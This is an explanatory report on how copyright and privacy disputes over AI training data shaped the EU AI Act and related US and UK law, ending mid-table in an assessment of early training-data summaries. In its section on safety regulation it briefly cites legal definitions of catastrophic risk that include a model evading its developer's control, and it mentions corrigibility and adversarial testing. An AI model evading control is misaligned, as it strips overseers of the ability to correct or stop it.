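# How disputes over AI training data have shaped AI safety regulation

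## What are the training-data disputes, and what is AI safety regulation meant to prevent?

Training data is the text, images, code, audio and other material from which an AI model learns. Much of it belongs to or describes people whose permission developers never sought. Since 2023, authors, artists, publishers, record companies and privacy groups have objected in court and before legislatures. They want payment, a right to refuse, or at least an account of what developers took. In the same years, governments began writing rules for a different problem, that the most capable models might escape human control or help someone build a weapon or break into vital computer systems. Both issues became part of the same laws and bills: the European Union's AI Act, American federal and state proposals, and a long-promised British bill. It is hard to judge whether the data disputes helped, delayed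 or barely changed the safety rules without knowing something about both.

### How a model learns, and where the copies are

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer feeds the program a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode grammar, facts and styles, and sometimes whole passages word for word. Models that make pictures or music predict different things but learn in much the same way.

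Crawlers, which are programs that download web pages automatically, supply a great deal of the material. Developers also license archives from publishers and picture agencies, buy printed books and scan them, and in some cases have downloaded books from pirate sites. Copies arise at several points:

1. The developer downloads or scans a work and stores it whole.
2. Software removes duplicates and junk and cuts the text into fragments, making further copies on the way.
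3. During training itself, the computers load those copies into memory and adjust the weights.
4. If the finished weights hold a passage so firmly that a user can get it back out, the model may itself be a copy. Lawyers call this memorisation, and courts disagree about it.
5. Once the model is in use, a chatbot may fetch a web page to answer a question (the technique is retrieval-augmented generation), and the answer may repeat the page's wording.

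A claimant can win on one of these and lose on another, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between the rulings so far.

### Two grievances

In the better-known complaint, a rightsholder (the person or company that owns the copyright in a work) objects that a developer copied the work without a licence. The usual remedy is money or an order to stop.

The other complaint concerns personal data, and anyone can make it, including people who have never published anything. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a legal basis to process information about an identifiable person, even if that information was already on the public web. Consent is one basis, but developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own purposes against the person's rights. People may also ask to see, correct or erase their data, but removing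 a fact from a model's billions of weights is much harder than deleting a row from a database. European regulators have brought cases over personal data, beginning with Italy's against ChatGPT in 2023. Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU, while the United States has no general federal privacy law.

One document can prompt both copyright and privacy complaints. Suppose a newspaper reports on a private citizen's divorce. The newspaper owns the copyright and can sell a licence to an AI developer, but the sale does not resolve the citizen's objection to the use of details of the divorce.

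### The European default: permitted unless the owner objects

The EU chose its copyright rule before chatbots became popular. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 allows anyone to copy "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Rightsholders may opt out by reserving their works, and for material online they should do so in a machine-readable form. If they do not opt out, a developer may mine their works without paying them.

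The EU's highest court has its first case on generative AI, brought by Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, against Google over the Gemini chatbot. The case raises the question of whether legislators in 2019 meant the text and data mining exception to cover machines that write competing articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court before its judges deliberate, gave an opinion that favours developers. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, concludes that training involves acts of reproduction but that the exception covers them. He also found no obstacle in the "three-step test", under which a copyright exception must apply only to special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

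The opinion does not bind the court, which may never rule on the point. Szpunar advised it to declare the training questions inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He thought the questions actually at issue were about what the chatbot does with news pages it fetches. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press summary of the opinion, anyone may report the facts in a news story. But a chatbot's provider may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot bypasses a paywall to reach the article, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

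German judges have been harder on developers. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for music, in its suit against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies and that the mining exception did not excuse them. GEMA won again in July 2026 against the American music generator Suno, which must pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, lists the four infringements the court found of the six sample songs: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had scraped them from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. On memorisation, the judges compared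 the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some of the original.

These rulings conflict with Szpunar's opinion less than the headlines suggest, because the exception he would apply covers only works the developer could lawfully access, and Suno fell outside it. A trade group that takes "training is generally allowed" to settle the matter in Europe is reading too much into it.

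### The American default: fair use, decided case by case

American copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. The Supreme Court has called the last factor the most important, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The outcome depends heavily on the facts, so a developer often learns whether its copying was lawful only after somebody sues.

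American copyright suits over AI are clearly increasing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), a running tally, listed 80 in early February 2026 and 90 on 10 March. By November the Congressional Research Service was citing a survey that counted more than 150. The tally is an imperfect measure because it counts each filing separately, even if a court later merges it with others, and includes suits against Anna's Archive, which is a pirate library, not an AI developer.

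Two federal judges in northern California ruled within days of each other in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair, calling generative AI "quintessentially transformative" and finding that Claude's outputs did not displace demand for the books. The judge also held that downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent "central library" was not fair. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a different judge excused even the pirate downloads, reasoning that they served the transformative purpose of training. His ruling was still riskier for developers in one respect, because he faulted the plaintiffs for failing to produce evidence of market harm and suggested that such harm might weigh "decisively" against fair use in other cases.

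The harm he had in mind was market dilution, in which AI-written books crowd out human ones on the same subjects, even if they copy none of the sentences. The *Bartz* judge did not accept this argument. If dilution counts, a developer can lose a case even if its model never repeats a protected line, and technical measures against memorisation will not protect it.

In July, a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated library, which pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. A lawyer for the authors called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery in history. The settlement doesn't change the finding that training was fair, so it offers little help to an author whose book the developer bought and scanned.

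In September 2026, the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rightsholder. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. According to the appeals judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions graded from great to irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. The trial court found that 2,243 headnotes had plainly been used in the memos. Ross used them for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw, and the appeals court held that this was not fair use. The decision may carry limited weight in suits over chatbots, because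 Ross's search engine only returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text of its own.

The policy arguments are similar. McSherry and Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warn in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that a narrower fair-use doctrine would also hurt researchers, journalists and people with disabilities, who are not parties to these cases. Kupferschmid (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that licensing supports AI innovation. Scholars disagree about whether a developer could find and pay the owners of millions of works, though the US Copyright Office has pointed out that some AI systems were trained only on licensed or public-domain works. The White House considers training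 on copyrighted works lawful, and the Justice Department has said the same in a brief supporting OpenAI, but the administration's stated policy is to let the courts decide.

### The British default: a licence, unless the research is non-commercial

British law, as written, is the strictest of the three. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on other people's works therefore needs their permission.

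The company can also train its model in another country. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its central claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The High Court ruled on the rest of the copyright case in November 2025, holding that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's pictures. The Munich court's MP3 comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the appeal to leave gaps (*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). British rightsholders thus have a favourable rule that is hard to enforce against a foreign developer, which helps explain why they turned to Parliament.

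### What safety regulation is for

Szpunar wrote in the introduction to his opinion that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. Safety regulation addresses another fraction. The term can cover rules on anything from faulty medical software to biased hiring tools, but here it means rules to prevent severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models, often called frontier models.

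California's 2025 frontier-model law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Such incidents include a model giving expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The AI Act covers a broader range of harms. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and fit into many products, and imposes extra duties for those with "systemic risk". This means the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

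The duties vary less than the definitions. Developers must assess risks, such as whether a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. They write a safety framework, which sets out what safeguards each dangerous ability would require and at what point. Before release they test the model, and often let outsiders try to break its safeguards. They report serious incidents to an authority, sometimes within days. Some laws also let a regulator halt a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. California's law relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead.

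These dangers don't depend on who owned the training data. A model trained only on licensed text could still help someone make nerve agents, and training on pirated text doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous.

### Three kinds of transparency

Training-data disputes and AI safety regulation overlap most often on disclosure. A novelist cannot easily sue over copying that she cannot detect. Representative Madeleine Dean is a sponsor of a bill that would give copyright holders access to training records. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that she complained there is "no path for creators to know if their work has been used". Safety regulators also want disclosure, but mainly about what a model can do and what its developer will do about it.

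The AI Act separately requires a public summary of training data (Article 53(1)(d)), unpublished technical documentation, and safety reporting for models with systemic risk. Politicians tend to call all three transparency. The requirements overlap, for example because the technical documentation also describes the training data, but a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind | Who reads it | What it contains | Harm it addresses |
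|---|---|---|---|
| Public training summary | Rightsholders, people whose data may be in the training set, researchers, the public | A general account of the sources and types of training data | Unlicensed copying; unlawful use of personal data |
| Technical documentation | Regulators on request; in a shorter version, firms that build on the model | Design, training method, data, computing power, test results, known limits | Faulty products; regulators unable to check compliance |
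| Safety reporting | Regulators; the public, where the law requires publication | Safety frameworks, risk assessments, results of dangerous-capability tests, serious incidents | Weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of human control |

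## How did a copyright clause get into the EU AI Act?

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (April 2021) was the first draft of the AI Act. It had no copyright duty and no special rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by use, with four levels of risk from minimal to unacceptable. Software that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, so its provider had to meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight. The scheme had no obvious place for a model that can write poems, screen applicants and explain chemistry, because such a model has no single use.

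National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the EU, saw this gap before ChatGPT existed. The Council's agreed position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added a title on "general purpose AI". It would apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation in which governments keep a say. National ambassadors approved this wording on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The Council's list of its main changes includes nothing on copyright.

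The wish to regulate general-purpose AI therefore did not come from the training-data disputes. But while the Council had only promised rules, the European Parliament wrote duties for models into the bill itself and added the copyright clause in the same article.

### Eleven days in April 2023

Parliament had no plans for a copyright clause at the start of 2023. In February Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of two members leading work on the bill, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By mid-April he and his colleagues were rewriting the text. Coulter and Mukherjee reconstruct the change in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, using interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, wanted rules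 for services like it, and an organisation backed by Elon Musk had issued an open letter warning of existential risk.

On 17 April the dozen members drafting the bill signed a letter in which they agreed with parts of the Musk-backed one and urged world leaders to hold a summit on controlling advanced AI. The same day, Tudorache and his co-leader, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, proposed that companies disclose any copyrighted material used to train generative AI. The clause came from politicians who were also worried about advanced AI, and at this stage nobody seems to have seen the two concerns as competing. People at the meetings told the reporters that the proposal had cross-party support. The members settled the details in about a week, and Tudorache was "positively surprised" at how easily they had agreed.

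Members also turned down stronger options. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted developers to ask rightsholders for permission before using their work, but his colleagues thought this too restrictive for a young industry. A source quoted in Inquirer Business' *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (2023) described an early proposal to ban training on copyrighted material altogether. These may be two accounts of the same idea, since requiring permission amounts to banning training without it. Either would have reversed the EU's 2019 opt-out rule. The compromise also left out some tougher safety ideas. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said there had been calls to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk.

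The clause was worded hastily. In early May the draft asked for "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* called this duty "impossible to comply with". Copyright arises without registration and lasts for decades after the author's death, so a developer with billions of scraped pages has no practical way to sort the protected ones from the rest. By mid-May, the version that the law firm Freshfields quoted asked for a "sufficiently detailed" summary. This ruled out a one-line summary, but developers still had to identify which pages were protected.

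Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The new duties are in Article 28b of the full text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). It covered "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Before releasing one, a provider had to:

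- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- check its datasets for suitability and bias;
- design and test the model for, among other things, predictability, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", a term from safety research for how far people can correct a system or shut it down;
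- write technical documentation, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI also had to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish the summary of copyrighted training data.

In this version, the safety duties applied to more models than the copyright duty did. They covered every foundation model, including small ones and those released under an open-source licence, while the copyright summary was required only for generative AI. Six months later, the copyright duty applied to more models than the safety duties.

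### Three governments against binding rules

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law in closed meetings called trilogues. According to a Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023, the negotiators spent most of the first three meetings on easier topics and on a failed attempt to agree which uses count as high-risk. Foundation models did not come up until the fourth meeting, on 24 October. Spain negotiated for the member governments because it then held the Council's rotating presidency.

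MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Spain was sceptical about making developers disclose their use of copyrighted data. But that autumn COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, described how Spain's drafters had expanded Parliament's clause. They proposed that the summary cover all training content, not just copyrighted material. They also proposed that developers show they respect opt-outs and publish their copyright policies.

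This suited groups whose aims differed from those of the authors who were suing. The *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), which Creative Commons and COMMUNIA issued the day before the October trilogue, called for openness about training data in general and opposed any duty to list every item. It also defended the text-and-data-mining exception, which many authors resent. The clause the EU adopted is closer to this statement than to anything Voss had asked for. But the statement probably didn't prompt Spain's redraft, because its signatories were already welcoming Spain's work on the subject.

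On 24 October the negotiators also seemed close to a deal on safety. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account of the talks, describes a tiered approach with stricter obligations for the most powerful models, most of which came from companies outside Europe. Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model.

Then France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for models of any size. Two model developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been pressing for lighter treatment. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper (summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate the applications. Model developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets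 describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act*, 2023).

Three days before the paper, Benifei had already said that the talks might progress if negotiators took foundation models out of the text and left them to later implementing acts, although "delegating is not the desired scenario". That retreat would have brought the text close to the Council's 2022 position.

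The joint paper threatened the copyright clause as much as the safety duties, because both depended on binding rules for models. Nothing in Agence Europe's summary suggests the data sheets would have covered copyrighted material. Rightsholders therefore had their own reason to oppose the plan.

On 23 November some fifteen European organisations of journalists, literary translators, scriptwriters and songwriters called for stricter transparency rules in the AI Act, as Mangin reported in *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. They wrote that data-protection and copyright law would not have "the slightest chance to work" unless the Act obliged developers to keep records and disclose their use of protected content. They also wanted companies to prove that they had trained their AI lawfully and to label what it produced. Government officials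 were meeting that day to seek a way out of the deadlock, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*.

In Mangin's account, the signatories asked for nothing on risk assessment, testing or dangerous capabilities. They defended binding rules on developers for their own members' sake, and any benefit to the safety duties was incidental. Others made the safety case. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that a group of AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that an Act without foundation models would be a historic failure, and that Amnesty International urged the three governments not to "compromise" the text.

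### The two-tier deal

According to the same report, Spain told Parliament's negotiators on 27 November that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. But the next day it sent national ambassadors a draft that put binding duties on two tiers of models. The draft is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

The base tier covered all general-purpose models. Their providers had to evaluate their models, keep technical documentation, give information to firms building on the models, mark output as artificial, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattack and help draw up codes of practice.

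The codes were the concession to France, Germany and Italy, which had wanted a code instead of a law. A provider could show that it met its duties under the Act by following a code that the Commission had approved. A provider that chose not to follow one would have to show that it complied by some other adequate means.

Spain proposed two thresholds for deciding which models belonged in the upper tier. The law would presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that it had a significant effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the amount used before anyone has tested the model. The presumption was rebuttable, so a developer could argue that its model posed no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission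 could also designate a smaller model or update the thresholds.

France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach as ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and the two sides reached a deal on the evening of 8 December after 38 hours of negotiation. Keller (2023) writes in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* that the rules for general-purpose AI were among the main points of contention "until the very end". The finished regulation is dated 13 June 2024, according to EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021). The base tier became Article 53, and the extra duties for systemic risk became Article 55.

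| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spain's draft, 28 November 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess and reduce risks | Providers of all foundation models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Who must evaluate the model | Providers of all foundation models | Providers of all general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, with adversarial testing |
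| Computing threshold for the upper tier | No upper tier | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who must publish a training summary | Providers of generative AI | Providers of all general-purpose models | Providers of all general-purpose models |
| What the summary covers | "training data protected under copyright law" | "content used for training" | "content used for training" |
| Separate copyright policy | No | Yes | Yes |

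After 28 November the copyright duties barely changed, while the safety rules changed in three ways. The computing threshold fell by a factor of ten. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took around 2 × 10^25 operations to train by outside estimates, which is below the November threshold but above the final one. Article 55 gained a requirement for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But developers of ordinary models no longer had to run evaluations to a set standard, although their technical documentation still has to include evaluation results.

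### What the new wording widened

Parliament's June text would have required developers to summarize only the training data protected by copyright. The adopted Article 53(1)(d) covers all training data, including public-domain books, government records and text generated by other models. It also covers data that raises privacy concerns but not copyright ones, such as a leaked list of names and addresses, which may not be creative enough for copyright protection. Keller thought the change was a clear improvement because developers would no longer have to separate protected works from unprotected ones and apply different standards to each.

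The duty also reached more developers. It now binds the provider of any general-purpose model, including one that releases its model as open source. Keller points out that such providers are exempt from the technical documentation duty but not from the summary. (An open-source model with systemic risk gets no exemption from either.)

Rightsholders lost out on detail. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) that emerged in the last weeks of negotiation describes a summary that is "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A developer may list its main datasets and describe the other sources in narrative form. Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* notes that the recital's stated aim is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. But a novelist who reads that a company trained on a large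 archive of books still does not know whether hers was among them. Keller expected the summaries to be enough to show whether a developer had used lawful sources. Members of the European Parliament evidently wanted more, and in March 2026 they called for an itemised list of all copyrighted works used in training, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*.

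The copyright policy in Article 53(1)(c) was also a mixed gain for rightsholders. It requires developers to identify and respect opt-outs, and a recital extends this to models trained outside Europe, though Keller doubted that this was legally feasible. But by citing Article 4 of the 2019 directive, the legislators treated AI training as text and data mining, and so as lawful by default. Keller thought this should end the argument over whether the 2019 exception covers generative AI. The Like Company case later reopened that argument, but the citation of Article 4 made the rightsholders' side harder to argue.

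### Did the clause help the safety tier or use up its bargaining room?

The copyright clause and the safety duties were in the same chapter of the bill, and neither would have survived without binding rules on models. Rightsholders therefore had a motive to defend those rules, and they issued a statement in the week when the rules were in most danger. They probably added some weight to a position that Parliament already held, but it is hard to credit them with more. Parliament had been insisting on rules for models since June, and the tiered approach was close to agreement a month before the statement. The three governments had still not changed their position a week after it. Spain's note of 28 November attributes its draft to the positions of the two institutions and to feedback from national delegations, and does not mention outside groups.

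France later found a use for the clause, although there would have been no binding training summary if it had won the argument in November 2023. By December 2024, a task force set up by its culture minister was drafting a template for the summary on France's behalf, according to CSPLA (2024), a French advisory council on copyright.

The opposite reading, that the copyright clause used up bargaining room the safety tier needed, has some merit. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* that the AI Act should not contain copyright provisions. The clause therefore gave German companies one more reason to dislike the chapter on models while their government was trying to weaken it. Negotiators were also short of time, with twelve topics on the agenda for the last trilogue.

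Between June and December 2023, the risk duties narrowed from all foundation models to the most powerful, while the training summary requirement widened from generative AI to all general-purpose models. The two changes have separate explanations, although together they look a little like a trade. Limiting the risk duties spared smaller developers an expensive risk management programme, and widening the summary requirement removed a sorting task that critics had called impossible.

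The documents from the last weeks count more directly against the idea that the copyright clause used up Parliament's bargaining power. The three governments reportedly objected to regulating models and to early sanctions. When Spain asked the other governments where they could be flexible on general-purpose models, it singled out energy reporting and an exemption for open-source models, not copyright. The threshold also fell tenfold after the copyright text was in the draft. If the clause had been using up Parliament's bargaining power, the safety tier should have got weaker in those ten days, but on the whole it got stronger.

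None of this rules out a private bargain. The Council's notes record positions and questions to governments, but any trade would have happened in the closed meetings, especially in the final 38 hours. Neither Spain's last note nor Keller's account of the deal explains who asked for the lower threshold or what they gave up for it.

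## What must developers disclose about training data in the EU, and how well do they do it?

The adopted AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content but doesn't define the phrase. Legislators left the definition to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office produced a six-page form in July 2025, and the best-known developers took most of a year to start filling it in.

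### Two duties that apply even to free models

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy that covers all of EU copyright law, not just text-and-data-mining opt-outs. Under Recital 106, this requirement also applies to models trained outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU market from laxer copyright rules elsewhere. The Act does not require providers to publish the policy.

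The training summary required by Article 53(1)(d) is the part of the disclosure that outsiders can see, and it is meant to help them enforce their rights (Recital 107). Under Recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has met the two duties, but does not assess work by work whether the copying was lawful. A developer that trained on a pirate library therefore meets the summary duty if it describes the library accurately, whatever a court later decides about the copying. Licensing all the training data does not exempt a developer from publishing a summary.

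The open-source exemption from technical documentation does not cover the training-data summary or the copyright policy. For a small open model, nearly all the remaining duties under Article 53 therefore come from the copyright dispute. A university team that gives its model away does not have to keep a record for regulators of how it tested the model, but it must publish a summary of the training data. These priorities seem backwards for a safety law but make more sense as copyright policy, because a novelist has the same complaint about copying whether the developer sells the model or gives it away.

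### What goes on the form

The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect, as part of its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template has three parts.

The developer first gives general information, including its name, the model's name, any older model it built on, and the date the model reached the EU market. For each medium (text, images, audio, video), it ticks one of three size bands and describes the type of content, such as fiction or source code. It also gives the languages covered and the date of the newest data. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens (word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Readers learn little from these bands. Maynard points out in a July 2026 blog post, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, that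 a small open model from Hugging Face falls in the same top band as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The list of data sources is the heart of the form, and the detail varies with the source:

| Source of data | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that others compiled and offer as free downloads | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the rest |
| Data under commercial licence from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
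| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages crawled by or for the developer | The crawlers and how they behave; dates; types of site; a list of the largest domains |
| User data | Whether it used people's chats with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models | Names of the models, or a description if they are not on the market |
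| Everything else, such as books it scanned itself | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium, so a developer has at most 33 to name per medium.

In the last part, on data processing, the developer describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal material, including child abuse images, terrorist content and pirated works. It must update the summary every six months if it trains the model further, or sooner if the new data significantly changes what the summary should say.

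Some disputes over training data concern material that the form leaves out or covers only in its vaguest fields. The mandatory fields exclude pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, so they would not help a publisher in Like Company's position. A developer that buys and scans books, as Anthropic did, can describe them in a sentence without naming any titles. The Commission's list of interests that the summary should serve covers copyright, data protection, consumer rights, non-discrimination, language diversity, research and fair competition, but not the prevention of catastrophic risk.

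### One million websites, two lists

Of everything the form requires, the list of crawled websites comes closest to showing rightsholders what a developer took. A large developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms, which the EU defines as having fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover, must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

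Suppose a large company and a start-up crawl the same million domains and train on what they collect. The company lists 100,000. The start-up would list 50,000 at 5%, but a cap limits its list to 1,000. An encyclopaedia ranked 12th appears on both lists, while a regional newspaper ranked 30,000th appears only on the company's. A novelist's website ranked 400,000th appears on neither, although both firms trained on it. If she blogs on a big hosting platform, the list names only the platform, because entries give only the domain, such as "example.com".

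The cap matters only for crawls of more than 20,000 domains. If both firms crawl 12,000 domains, the company lists 1,200 and the start-up 600.

The scope of the 10% rule has caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The wording best fits a count of domains, as in the example, but a developer might read it as covering the sites that together supply 10% of the content. On that reading, if the 300 biggest sites supply a tenth of the text, the company's list would shrink from 100,000 names to 300.

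Developers that rely on somebody else's crawl don't have to list the domains it covers. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that downloads it only has to give its name and a link. This can help rightsholders more than a list of domains would, because anyone can search Common Crawl's index for particular pages. But rightsholders still can't tell whether the developer filtered out their pages.

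### Whole lists or trade secrets

When the AI Office drew up the form, rightsholders wanted to know which works developers had used, while developers regarded their choice of data as a trade secret. Developers had become more secretive as competition grew, according to *How to train your GPAI model* by the law firm Slaughter and May. The AI Office ran a consultation from July to September 2024 that attracted more than 430 responses, and 111 organisations and individuals later commented on its draft.

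In the CSPLA report, the French task force sided with rightsholders. It argued that the Act did not rule out a list of the protected content used in training. It also considered the summary inseparable from the copyright policy, and wanted the form to show how a developer respects opt-outs. The Commission adopted the opt-out proposal but rejected the list, reasoning that details of individual works would go beyond a "summary".

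Open Future (2024), a think tank that works on the digital commons, had published its own blueprint. It argued that people other than copyright holders also had a legitimate interest in the data, and this broader view prevailed. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group recognised its own categories of data source in the final template. But it had also asked for the precise size and composition of datasets, and the Commission required only broad ranges.

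The Commission's reasoning for protecting trade secrets is strongest for licensed data, because a publisher that sold its archive already knows who bought it. It is weaker for works taken without a licence, whose owners have no contract to consult. If these owners ask whether a developer scraped a domain that is not on the list, the Commission only recommends that the developer answer in good faith.

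Full domain lists might reveal little to competitors, though they might embarrass the developers who publish them. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggests that all the large developers train on essentially the same public material, so their lists would be nearly identical. The group cannot prove this while the lists remain unpublished.

Developers have another motive for being vague, because a detailed summary could help someone sue them. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the disclosures may create legal exposure in some jurisdictions. It adds that rightsholders in Europe must still prove that a developer used their content and infringed their rights. A list of domains may be enough to start an enquiry but will rarely settle it, since naming a newspaper doesn't show which of its articles were used.

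### The first five summaries

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and the Mozilla Foundation were the first to grade developers' training data summaries, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). They looked for every summary published by January 2026, using search engines and checking model pages, legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, none of which had published one. They found four summaries from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary under the Act.

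The researchers broke the form into 242 checks, ranging from whether the provider's name is there to whether a description is clear. They scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted it by importance. They then averaged the results into one score for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and another for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it). They counted optional fields, to reward developers who volunteer more, and ignored fields that did not apply.

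| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant detail |
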